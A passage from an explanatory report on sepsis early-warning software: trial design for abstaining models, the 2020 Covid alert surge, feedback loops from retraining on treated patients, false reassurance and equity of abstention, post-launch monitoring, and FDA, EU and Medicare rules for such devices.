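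To isolate the effect of withholding scores for unfamiliar patients, a trial would have to use the same model, display and staff instructions in both groups. The system would withhold those scores in one group, as COMPOSER does now, and score everyone in the other.

The second version would raise more alarms at the same threshold. If patients did better with the first, that might be only because staff had fewer alarms to answer, and any hospital can reduce alarms by raising the threshold. The researchers should therefore use past data to set a threshold for each version so that both send the same number of alarms per patient-hour. Any remaining difference in patient outcomes would then come from which patients set off the alarms.

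Randomizing whole departments would work better than randomizing individual patients, because a nurse with alert fatigue from one version's false alarms would also be slower to answer the other version. Each department would switch between versions every few months, in random order. It would then serve as its own comparison, and seasonal changes would affect both versions about equally.

Both versions should also run silently everywhere, like the hidden alert in SCREEN, so that researchers can identify the patients for whom the two versions give different results and analyze those patients separately. Most patients would get the same result from either version, and including them makes a real difference harder to see.

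Deaths would be an impractical main outcome. If 10% of septic patients died when the system scored everyone and 9.75% died when it could abstain, a trial would need about 450,000 septic patients to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. Randomizing whole departments would raise that number further. The two San Diego departments see about 2,900 septic patients a year.

A trial could instead measure how often staff respond promptly to true alarms, since reducing false alarms is supposed to improve this. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 770 true alarms, and somewhat more after allowing for differences between departments. The trial would also need to record antibiotics given to patients without infections, delays for septic patients for whom the system withheld a score, and the time staff spent on extra checks.

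A separate comparison could test what to do with the indeterminate patients. In departments where the system abstains, it could randomly either hide an indeterminate result or prompt the nurse to repeat the measurements within half an hour. Randomizing individual patients would be more reasonable here, because the prompt concerns one patient's next check. If the prompt doesn't lead to earlier treatment for those who turn out to have sepsis, the extra checks are probably not worth the nurses' time.

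## How warning systems fail in use

A warning system that helped patients during a trial can stop helping them a year later. This can happen because the mix of patients changes, or because the system itself alters the records it learns from or the habits of the staff who use it.

### The alert surge of spring 2020

When Covid reached American hospitals in early 2020, sepsis alerts rose while the number of patients fell. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from Epic's original sepsis model, with at most one per patient per day.

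| Week relative to the first Covid case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Same week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this explains only part of the rise. By the third week, the hospitals had 3,525 fewer patients. Even if none of those patients would have set off an alert, the usual 953 alerts a day would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The share reached 21% because there were also 410 more alerts a day. On a 30-bed ward, alerts rose from about three a day to six.

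The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid patient, because nurses had reported getting too many. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) calls the alerts spurious and attributes them to distribution shift. The model had learned the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis from earlier patients, and Covid changed that relationship.

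Wong and colleagues are more cautious, because they didn't measure the model's accuracy. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have correctly identified very ill patients. Those alerts could still have been a nuisance, because staff probably already knew these patients were in danger and hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection.

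A check for unfamiliar patients, like the one in COMPOSER, might not have helped. A Covid patient with a fever, fast breathing and failing organs looks much like the septic patients in the reference set, so the system would probably have given a score. The check can't detect that familiar readings now have a different cause. Retraining wasn't a quick remedy either. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* points out that after an abrupt change there are no earlier data to retrain on.

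Pausing the alert was therefore a reasonable decision, though neither paper reports what happened to patients with bacterial sepsis while it was off.

Most shifts are less dramatic. Finlayson and colleagues warn that a routine update to the electronic record can change a variable's definition, and that paying hospitals more for sepsis cases has increased the number of recorded diagnoses. They recommend that IT departments flag every change to the data a model uses and that clinicians report predictions that seem wrong. At Michigan, nurses' complaints led to the pause, which is some evidence that clinicians' reports are useful.

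### When a good alarm looks false

An effective alarm can look inaccurate because staff prevent some of the events it predicts. Suppose the example hospital turns on its system, which flags 114 of 1,000 patients. Sixteen of the 114 would deteriorate without help, but early treatment prevents eight of those events.

| | Alarms hidden from staff | Alarms visible |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms followed by an event | 16 | 8 |
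| Alarms recorded as false | 98 | 106 |
| Events without an alarm | 4 | 4 |
| PPV | 14% | 7% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The eight patients whom the alarm helped most now count as false alarms. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, it will learn that patients like the 114 have a 7% risk. That is below the 9% break-even probability for a cost ratio of ten, so the retrained model stays silent. Among the next 1,000 patients all 20 events happen, and retraining on those records brings the alarms back. (Real patients don't all have the same risk, so a real model would lose the alarms nearest its threshold first.)

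Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe the same loop for a septic shock model whose alarms lead doctors to give fluids and hydrocortisone. They worry that clinicians will lose trust in a useful model because it seems to exaggerate the risk. According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a drop in a model's ability to rank patients by risk after launch can be a sign that the model is helping patients.

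A model's wrong prediction can also lead to outcomes that seem to confirm it. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for stem-cell transplant patients, so the hospital doesn't offer them ECMO and they die. After being retrained on these deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance for the next transplant patients.

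Sepsis labels can contain a similar error, because researchers identify suspected infection from orders for antibiotics and cultures. If a false alarm prompts those orders, the record may list the patient as septic. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which the false-positive rate kept growing with each update when clinicians accepted every prediction.

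### How much retraining hurts

Retraining a model on records that its own warnings have changed can make it less accurate, but estimates of the loss vary widely. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated a model that predicts death in intensive care. They divided old records into ten periods and retrained the model after each one. For a share of the deaths it had predicted correctly, they changed the record to show survival, as if staff had acted on the warning. When they changed only 5% of these deaths, average specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48 at a threshold chosen for 90% sensitivity, so false alarms rose from 40 to 52 per 100 survivors. In the published version of the study, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after retraining, according to HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach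 Available in ICU Setting* (2023).

Prevented deaths may not be the main cause of that loss. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients the model correctly rated as safe died of neglect. A model has to use a much lower threshold to keep 90% sensitivity when some apparently safe patients die, and this produces many more false alarms.

Data from a working system suggest a smaller effect. CHARTwatch has predicted deterioration on medical wards at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts. The clinicians had already expected 36, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. The researchers also simulated retraining, and judged that CHARTwatch's real effect was closest to the runs in which alerts saved 10% of correctly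 flagged patients. In those runs, each retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. Retraining once would probably do little harm, but retraining every few months for years could make the model considerably worse.

### Correcting for the alarm's own effect

Colacci and colleagues found that it may help to remove patients who had an alert but no event before retraining. In the example hospital, however, this would delete 106 of the 114 flagged patients and keep only the eight who deteriorated, so flagged patients would appear to have a 100% risk in the new records alone. Vaid and colleagues tried removing all patients whose predictions staff had acted on, and also tried marking those patients in the model's data. Neither method fully restored specificity.

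The hospital could instead count the outcome as unknown for any patient who had an alarm and was treated, as the joint model does for patients whom doctors treated before shock. Balcarcel and colleagues favor models that estimate what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment. Both approaches can give wrong results when doctors treat patients for reasons that aren't in the record.

Randomly hiding some alarms would avoid that problem, but it is slow and ethically difficult once staff believe the alarm works. If the example hospital hid alarms for a tenth of its patients, it would collect about 11 hidden alarms per 1,000 patients, and one or two of them would be true. Estimating the PPV to within a few percentage points would take tens of thousands of patients.

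Any of these methods works better if the hospital knows which alarms staff acted on. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Akhil Vaid recommends that health systems start tracking the patients whom predictions have affected. Tracking them from the first day takes little effort, whereas the records are very hard to reconstruct later.

### Silence read as safety

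Staff may take the absence of an alarm as evidence that a patient is well. This is partly justified if the system has cleared the patient, but not if it has abstained. In the earlier example of a system that abstained on 200 of 1,000 patients, 2 of the 738 cleared patients deteriorated (0.3%), compared with 4 of the 200 patients on whom it abstained (2%). The second group's risk was about seven times as high. If the screen shows nothing in either case, a nurse can't tell which group a patient is in.

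False reassurance does the most harm when a system misses many cases. Suppose that without an alarm, staff recognize 70 of every 100 septic patients in time. An alarm raises that rate to 90% for the patients it flags, but staff relax about the others and recognize only 60% of them in time. If the alarm has 80% sensitivity, staff recognize 16 more flagged patients in time and 2 fewer unflagged ones. At 33%, the original Epic model's sensitivity at Michigan, the gain is 6.6 and the loss is 6.7. The response rates are invented, but they show that a small loss of vigilance can cancel the benefit of an insensitive alarm.

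Over-reliance on software is well documented elsewhere in medicine. Finlayson and colleagues cite a mammogram-reading program that made radiologists less likely to detect disease. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, clinicians missed more diagnoses when software withheld its prediction, which is the most direct evidence that a blank result can mislead them.

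In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) simulated the effect of hiding predictions from emergency clinicians. One model predicted at triage whether a patient would die or go to intensive care, and another predicted whether a patient leaving the department would return within 30 days. The table gives the AUC of the final decisions.

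| Task and hospital | Model alone | Clinicians alone | Clinicians shown everything | Uncertain predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Hiding the model's uncertain predictions prevented nearly all the harm from over-reliance at discharge, where the model was worse than the clinicians. At triage, the model was better than the clinicians, and hiding these predictions removed most of its benefit. Abstaining therefore protects well against a weak model but can withhold useful predictions when the model is strong.

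However, the simulation can't measure false reassurance, because Brown and colleagues assumed that clinicians change their minds only when a model rates a patient as sicker than they had thought. The absence of an alert could therefore never mislead them. Brown and colleagues also warn that if staff learn that the software hides its uncertain predictions, they may put too much trust in the ones it shows.

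A better design may be to show that the system is uncertain and why. Shashikumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling users that a case was unusual helped them notice and correct a model's mistakes. They also note that a patient with a lot of missing data can get a low score, which gives staff false confidence, and that labeling such a patient indeterminate may reduce the harm. On a ward, a nurse who saw "not assessed: last blood pressure six hours ago" would know that the system had not scored the patient and that it needed a new reading to do so. Nobody has shown that this wording improves care, but it is harder to mistake for an all-clear than an empty box.

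### Who waits longest for an alarm

A rule that holds back the alarm when the risk estimate is uncertain will do so more often for patients whom staff measure less. In the earlier worked examples, the quantile rule held back the alarm for the patient with few measurements, even though his mean risk was higher than the other patient's.

This often does little harm, because staff tend to measure healthy patients less often. COMPOSER rejected non-septic hours about twice as often as septic ones. But Shashikumar and colleagues note that how often staff take measurements also depends on the type of unit and its routines, and some settings are "data deserts" where staff take few measurements. A sick patient on a thinly staffed ward could have a wide interval for reasons unrelated to their health.

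Conformal methods can disadvantage a group in another way. Suppose a system rejects no more than 5% of ordinary patients, and 2% of patients belong to a group that is rare in the reference data. The system could reject everyone in that group and still meet the 5% limit.

Most warning scores in use have never been tested in important patient subgroups, according to *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. Byrd (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model*, tested another Epic product at eight Midwestern hospitals. Measures of bias were 14% worse for patients who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, and 19% worse for those who chose not to disclose their ethnicity. Epic didn't report the model's performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex.

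The results for CHARTwatch are more encouraging. *Equity Signals from a Deployed Early Warning Model* reports that the model's sensitivity was equitable across social groups, with no detected differences between groups in deaths or transfers to intensive care. However, a single hospital may have too few deaths in its smaller groups to reveal a difference.

None of these results concern abstention, and no developer of a sepsis warning system appears to have published how often the system abstains by race, sex, age or language. COMPOSER's published abstention rates are broken down only by septic versus non-septic hours and by type of unit. Brown and colleagues knew of no earlier study of whether hiding predictions is fair. In their simulation, hiding a realistic model's doubtful predictions usually made error rates more equal between groups than showing all predictions did. That is mildly reassuring,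 but even if error rates are equal at one decision, alarms could still come later for some patients than for others.

The simplest safeguard is to make every abstention prompt a new measurement, so that patients with sparse records get more attention instead of less. A hospital could also limit how many times in a row the system can wait before it must decide based on the mean risk. The patient with few measurements would then get his alarm, as he did under Chow's rule. There is no evidence yet that either safeguard works. Hospitals that use abstaining systems could start by publishing abstention rates and times to alarm for each group.

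### Monitoring before and after launch

Before launch, a hospital can run the system on live data without showing staff the alerts. *P-WIN deployment* describes such a silent run of a warning model for children's intensive care. The model detected 8 of 10 cardiac arrests and produced 0.21 alerts per patient-day, or about four a day in a 20-bed unit. Only 4% of the alerts were true, which the developers concede may be too low for an alert that interrupts staff. A silent run lets a hospital find such problems before nurses start receiving alerts. It is also the last chance to record outcomes that the alarms haven't changed.

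The San Diego team ran COMPOSER silently too, as Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024) describe in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*. After launch, the team used a dashboard to check that the input data stayed within set limits, and measured sensitivity and PPV every two weeks. It had a written plan to retrain the model if performance fell below preset thresholds.

Two weeks is a short time to judge a PPV. COMPOSER sent about 108 alerts in that time, so if 20% of alerts are true in the long run, the two-week figure will vary by chance between roughly 12% and 28%. A more serious problem is that successful treatment lowers the PPV. In the example hospital, preventing half of the flagged events cut it from 14% to 7%, so a rule that starts retraining when the PPV falls would do so because the alarm had worked. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) observe that researchers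 agree much less about which measures to monitor in this situation than about how to validate a model initially.

Hospitals can also track measures that don't depend on outcomes, such as the share of patients with an alarm. In Wong and colleagues' data, this share stayed between 8.5% and 9.6% for the nine weeks up to the first Covid case. A standard Shewhart chart, which signals at three standard deviations above the average, would have signaled at about 10.3%. The share reached 10.6% in the tenth week, at least a week before Michigan's pause. These figures pool 24 hospitals, and a single hospital's would vary more, but the calculation needs only counts of alerts and patients.

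The abstention rate, the share of results the model marks as indeterminate, is just as easy to track. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest using the weekly or monthly rate to trigger an update. A sudden rise could mean that new kinds of patients are arriving or that a laboratory feed has broken, and the hospital should find out which before retraining the model. A steady rate doesn't rule out a change in patients, because a disease like Covid can produce readings similar to those in the training data.

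Somebody also needs the authority to switch the system off. At Michigan, the hospital's clinical AI governing committee had that authority, and one of its strengths was that nurses' complaints reached it. Finlayson and colleagues advise hospitals to make it easy for clinicians to report problems and to tell them the outcome. But a committee that meets monthly can't respond to a data feed that breaks overnight, so a named person on call should be able to pause the alarms. The plan for a pause should cover how staff will screen patients in the meantime and what evidence the hospital needs before turning the alarms back on.

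## Regulation of sepsis warning software

Before a hospital installs a warning system, a regulator may require the maker to show how accurate the system is. In the United States, this depends on whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers the software a medical device.

### When an alarm counts as a device

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from device rules. The consultancy transcript Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) gives the FDA's current reading of the law, issued in January 2026. To be exempt, software must meet four conditions:

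- It doesn't analyze medical images, signals or patterns, such as a stream of repeated measurements.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional without directing the decision.
- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), lists a sepsis alarm as a device because it fails the last two conditions. Software that warns of deterioration from hourly pulse and oxygen readings fails all four. The last condition is the hardest for any alarm to meet, because staff who must act quickly have little time to check the software's reasoning.

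The prediction window alone can determine whether the FDA enforces its medical device rules on software. The agency doesn't intend to enforce them on software that estimates a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would regulate the same software if the prediction were for an event in the next 24 hours.

A sepsis alarm that shows its uncertainty would still be a medical device, because the decision it supports is urgent. The guidance recommends that exempt software tell users about missing or unexpected data, which would be just as useful in a sepsis alarm.

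Law firms disagree about how much the January revision changed. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift and notes that the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that most existing policy remains in place. Covington is right about sepsis alarms, which still count as medical devices.

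### Why many models have no clearance

Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance. Epic released it four years before the FDA's 2022 guidance, under which software that predicts sepsis is a device. MedTech Dive later reported that, before the guidance, people in the field had distinguished predicting sepsis from diagnosing it and weren't sure that prediction made software a device.

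The FDA had no device class for sepsis software until 2024, so the first applicant had to ask the agency to create one. The FDA's authority is less clear over models that hospitals build for themselves, because a hospital using its own software on its own patients isn't selling a product. The FDA's guidance is not binding, and the agency chooses where to enforce the law.

In late May 2026, *FDA Product Code SAK*, a page in a commercial database, listed only two products in the sepsis class, and neither was Epic's model or COMPOSER. The FDA's requirements for sepsis software have therefore had little influence on the best-known systems in use.

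### The rules for sepsis software

The FDA (2024) created the class, numbered 21 CFR 880.6316, when it authorized the Sepsis ImmunoScore from a company called Prenosis. Products in the class carry moderate risk and must meet seven "special controls":

| Control | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Clinical testing | Compare results with a justified reference diagnosis in representative patients, and report subgroups |
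| Technical testing | Test the effect of missing inputs and small input errors |
| Software checks | Verify the software and analyze its hazards |
| Human factors | Show that users can interpret the output correctly |
| Display | Give users the information they need to interpret the output |
| Labeling | Describe the evidence and the situations in which performance may be worse |
| After launch | Monitor performance in real use and tell users the results |

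These controls address several of the failures seen in hospitals, including distribution shift and over-reliance. But they don't require a trial of patient outcomes, or specifically require makers to report lead time, false alarms per patient-hour or an uncertainty interval. A system that usually flags sepsis after the doctor has recognized it could therefore meet them.

### The Sepsis ImmunoScore

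ImmunoScore works more like a blood test than an alarm. A doctor requests the score after suspecting sepsis and ordering a blood culture, and gets one result. It would not have helped the man recovering from bowel surgery until somebody suspected an infection.

The Sepsis ImmunoScore software gives no score when required inputs are missing. Twelve of its 22 inputs are compulsory, according to *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, Innolitics' copy of the FDA's decision summary. While any of these is missing, the screen lists the tests that staff still need to order or are waiting for. If any is still missing after three and a half hours, it shows "No Result". The software estimates any of the other ten inputs that are missing, including lactate, and marks them as unavailable. The score has no uncertainty interval, and the FDA warns that a score of 20 does not mean a 20% risk.

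Prenosis tested the score on patients at three hospitals. Of 698 patients in the main results, 151 had sepsis within 24 hours. The AUC was 0.81, and the share with sepsis rose from 3% in the lowest risk category to 70% in the highest. However, 99 of the 151 already had sepsis when the score appeared, so the score could have predicted sepsis in only about a third of the cases.

The company set the boundary between low and medium risk so that half of the patients without sepsis would fall above it, because half of such patients already received antibiotics within three hours of a blood culture. This makes the threshold no worse than current practice, but it builds existing overtreatment into the weight given to false alarms relative to missed cases.

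### The clearance of April 2026

Bayesian Health's Sepsis Flagging Device is much closer to the alarms that hospitals use on wards. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* identifies it as the commercial version of TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system whose outcome study compared prompt responses to alerts with slower ones. The FDA cleared the device on April 30, 2026 (K250680).

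According to the FDA's clearance summary (2026), the software monitors adults throughout their stay in the emergency department or hospital, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. It uses 115 inputs and updates within an hour of new data. If the risk is high enough, it displays a flag, which staff should not use as the sole basis for a decision.

Bayesian Health used the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, in this case ImmunoScore. Bayesian Health's study covered 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. A computer first screened out patients who clearly had no sepsis, and doctors decided whether the rest had it.

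| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Positive agreement: septic encounters flagged within 24 hours of onset | 185 of 233 (79.4%) | 74.2–84.6% |
| Negative agreement: non-septic encounters never flagged | 6,715 of 7,499 (89.5%) | 88.8–90.2% |
| PPV of individual flags | 221 of 1,895 (11.7%) | 10.0–13.2% |

The study plan required the lower end of both agreement intervals to exceed 80%, but for positive agreement it was 74.2%. To meet this target, the device would have had to flag about 198 of the 233 septic encounters in time, 13 more than it did. The FDA cleared it based on "the totality of device performance", including the results for individual flags.

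The agency's explanation is that PPV depends on the base rate, which was about 3% in Bayesian Health's study and much higher among ImmunoScore's patients. This is correct but incomplete. If staff treated ImmunoScore's top two categories as an alarm, its sensitivity would be 82% and its specificity 66%. Its PPV was 40% in its own study but would fall to 7% at a base rate of 3%, lower than the new device's. However, the two specificities aren't comparable, because ImmunoScore had the harder task of separating septic patients from others whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis, while Bayesian Health's study also included many patients who were easy to rule out.

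The summary gives more information about false alarms than about timing. An emergency department with 100 encounters a day could expect about 25 flags, three of them true. At that PPV, the average flag is worth raising if a miss is at least 7.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The summary doesn't give the hours of monitoring, so the rate per patient-hour can't be compared with COMPOSER's.

The FDA summary gives no lead times. A flag apparently counted as correct if it came up to 24 hours before or after onset, so some of the 185 detected cases may have involved no advance warning. The inputs include medications, procedures and requests for specialist advice, so, as with the original Epic model, it is unclear how many flags came only after a doctor had begun to act. ImmunoScore's summary separated patients who already had sepsis from those who developed it later, and the same breakdown here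 would have partly resolved this uncertainty. CIDRAP repeats the claim that the system can flag sepsis up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects it, but nothing in the FDA summary supports that figure.

Bayesian Health tested the effect of missing data by removing inputs and filling the gaps with estimates, but the summary doesn't give the results or mention an uncertainty interval or indeterminate label. The cleared device and the joint model both came from Johns Hopkins, but a nurse using the device sees only a flag or no flag.

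The summary reports no significant differences by race, sex, age or ethnicity. This is weak reassurance, because the margin of error for a group with 30 septic encounters would be about 14 percentage points.

Updating the model may also be slow. FDA's database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, lists no "predetermined change control plan", which would let the company make changes agreed in advance without another application. A major retraining could therefore need a new review, and the first application took nearly 14 months. A new review would protect patients from untested changes but also delay fixes when the mix of patients shifts.

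### Medicare's extra payment

In September 2026, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare, the US insurance program mainly for people over 65, had approved a new technology add-on payment for the device. Medicare normally pays a hospital a set amount for a stay, and the add-on helps cover the cost of a new product. The National Law Review counts 19 such approvals starting in fiscal 2027. CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicare, expects payments for new technologies to rise by about $779 million that year.

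A Medicare add-on payment doesn't necessarily mean that a product improves outcomes. HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) explains that, under an alternative pathway, applicants whose technology has a special FDA designation have had to show only that it is costly, not that it is new or substantially improves care. Medicare is closing that pathway, starting with applications for 2028, according to ACC's *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026). Future applicants will have to demonstrate clinical improvement.

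Add-on payments could change hospitals' behavior more than regulatory clearance does. Hospitals have used uncleared models for years, but add-on payments give them a financial reason to prefer cleared ones. The payments also reward hospitals for adopting the software before anyone has established that its alarms save lives.

### European rules

The European Union has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a professional can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and class III, the highest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A sepsis alarm plausibly belongs in class IIb or III. An independent organization called a notified body must assess it before sale.

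European hospitals can build and use their own devices without assessment by a notified body, but only under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. Some older commercial software also has until the end of 2028 to comply. European patients may therefore encounter systems that no notified body has assessed, just as American patients encounter models that the FDA has not cleared.

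The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for medical AI that a notified body must assess. These include requirements for data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and stated levels of accuracy. The Act as adopted set them to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. On either timetable, they do not yet apply to sepsis alarms in December 2026.

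The European Medical Device Regulation goes further than the American rules in requiring a clinical evaluation that weighs a device's benefits against its risks. Makers of class III devices usually have to run a clinical investigation as well. But that investigation need not be a randomized trial, and neither set of rules requires proof that an alarm reduces deaths.

### Should clearance require an outcome trial?

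A 2026 analysis found that only three of 1,357 AI devices authorized by the FDA had been evaluated on patient-centered outcomes, such as survival. Many of the others read medical images, where accuracy may be a reasonable substitute for those outcomes. Accuracy is a poor substitute when evaluating an alarm, because an alarm's benefit also depends on its timing and on how staff respond.

An accuracy study also can't detect harms like the extra *C. difficile* infections in the SCREEN trial, so a regulator can't use it to weigh those harms against any lives saved. Hiding alarms in a control group becomes harder once staff trust them, so the period before clearance may be the best chance to measure both.

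The main objection to such a trial is its size. Detecting a fall in sepsis deaths from 10% to 8.5%, about the relative reduction that SCREEN reported, would take roughly 11,700 septic patients, and more if the trial randomized whole hospitals. If 3% of encounters involved sepsis, as in Bayesian Health's study, the trial would need about 390,000 encounters, more than six times as many as the CONCERN trial had. A large company might manage this, but a university group probably couldn't. The maker might also retrain the model before the results arrived.

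A stricter rule could reduce the evidence available about these models. Bayesian Health had to publish its missed target because it applied for clearance. If clearance required a trial costing many millions of dollars while uncleared models stayed in use, fewer companies would apply, and hospitals would keep using the models they know least about.

Requiring a randomized trial before clearance seems premature while enforcement is so uneven. Regulators would do better to clear an alarm on its accuracy, lead time and false alarms per patient-hour, then make continued clearance depend on a randomized rollout. Hospitals usually install software in stages anyway, so randomizing the order, as SCREEN did with its wards, would cost little extra. Medicare could limit the add-on payment to hospitals that take part.
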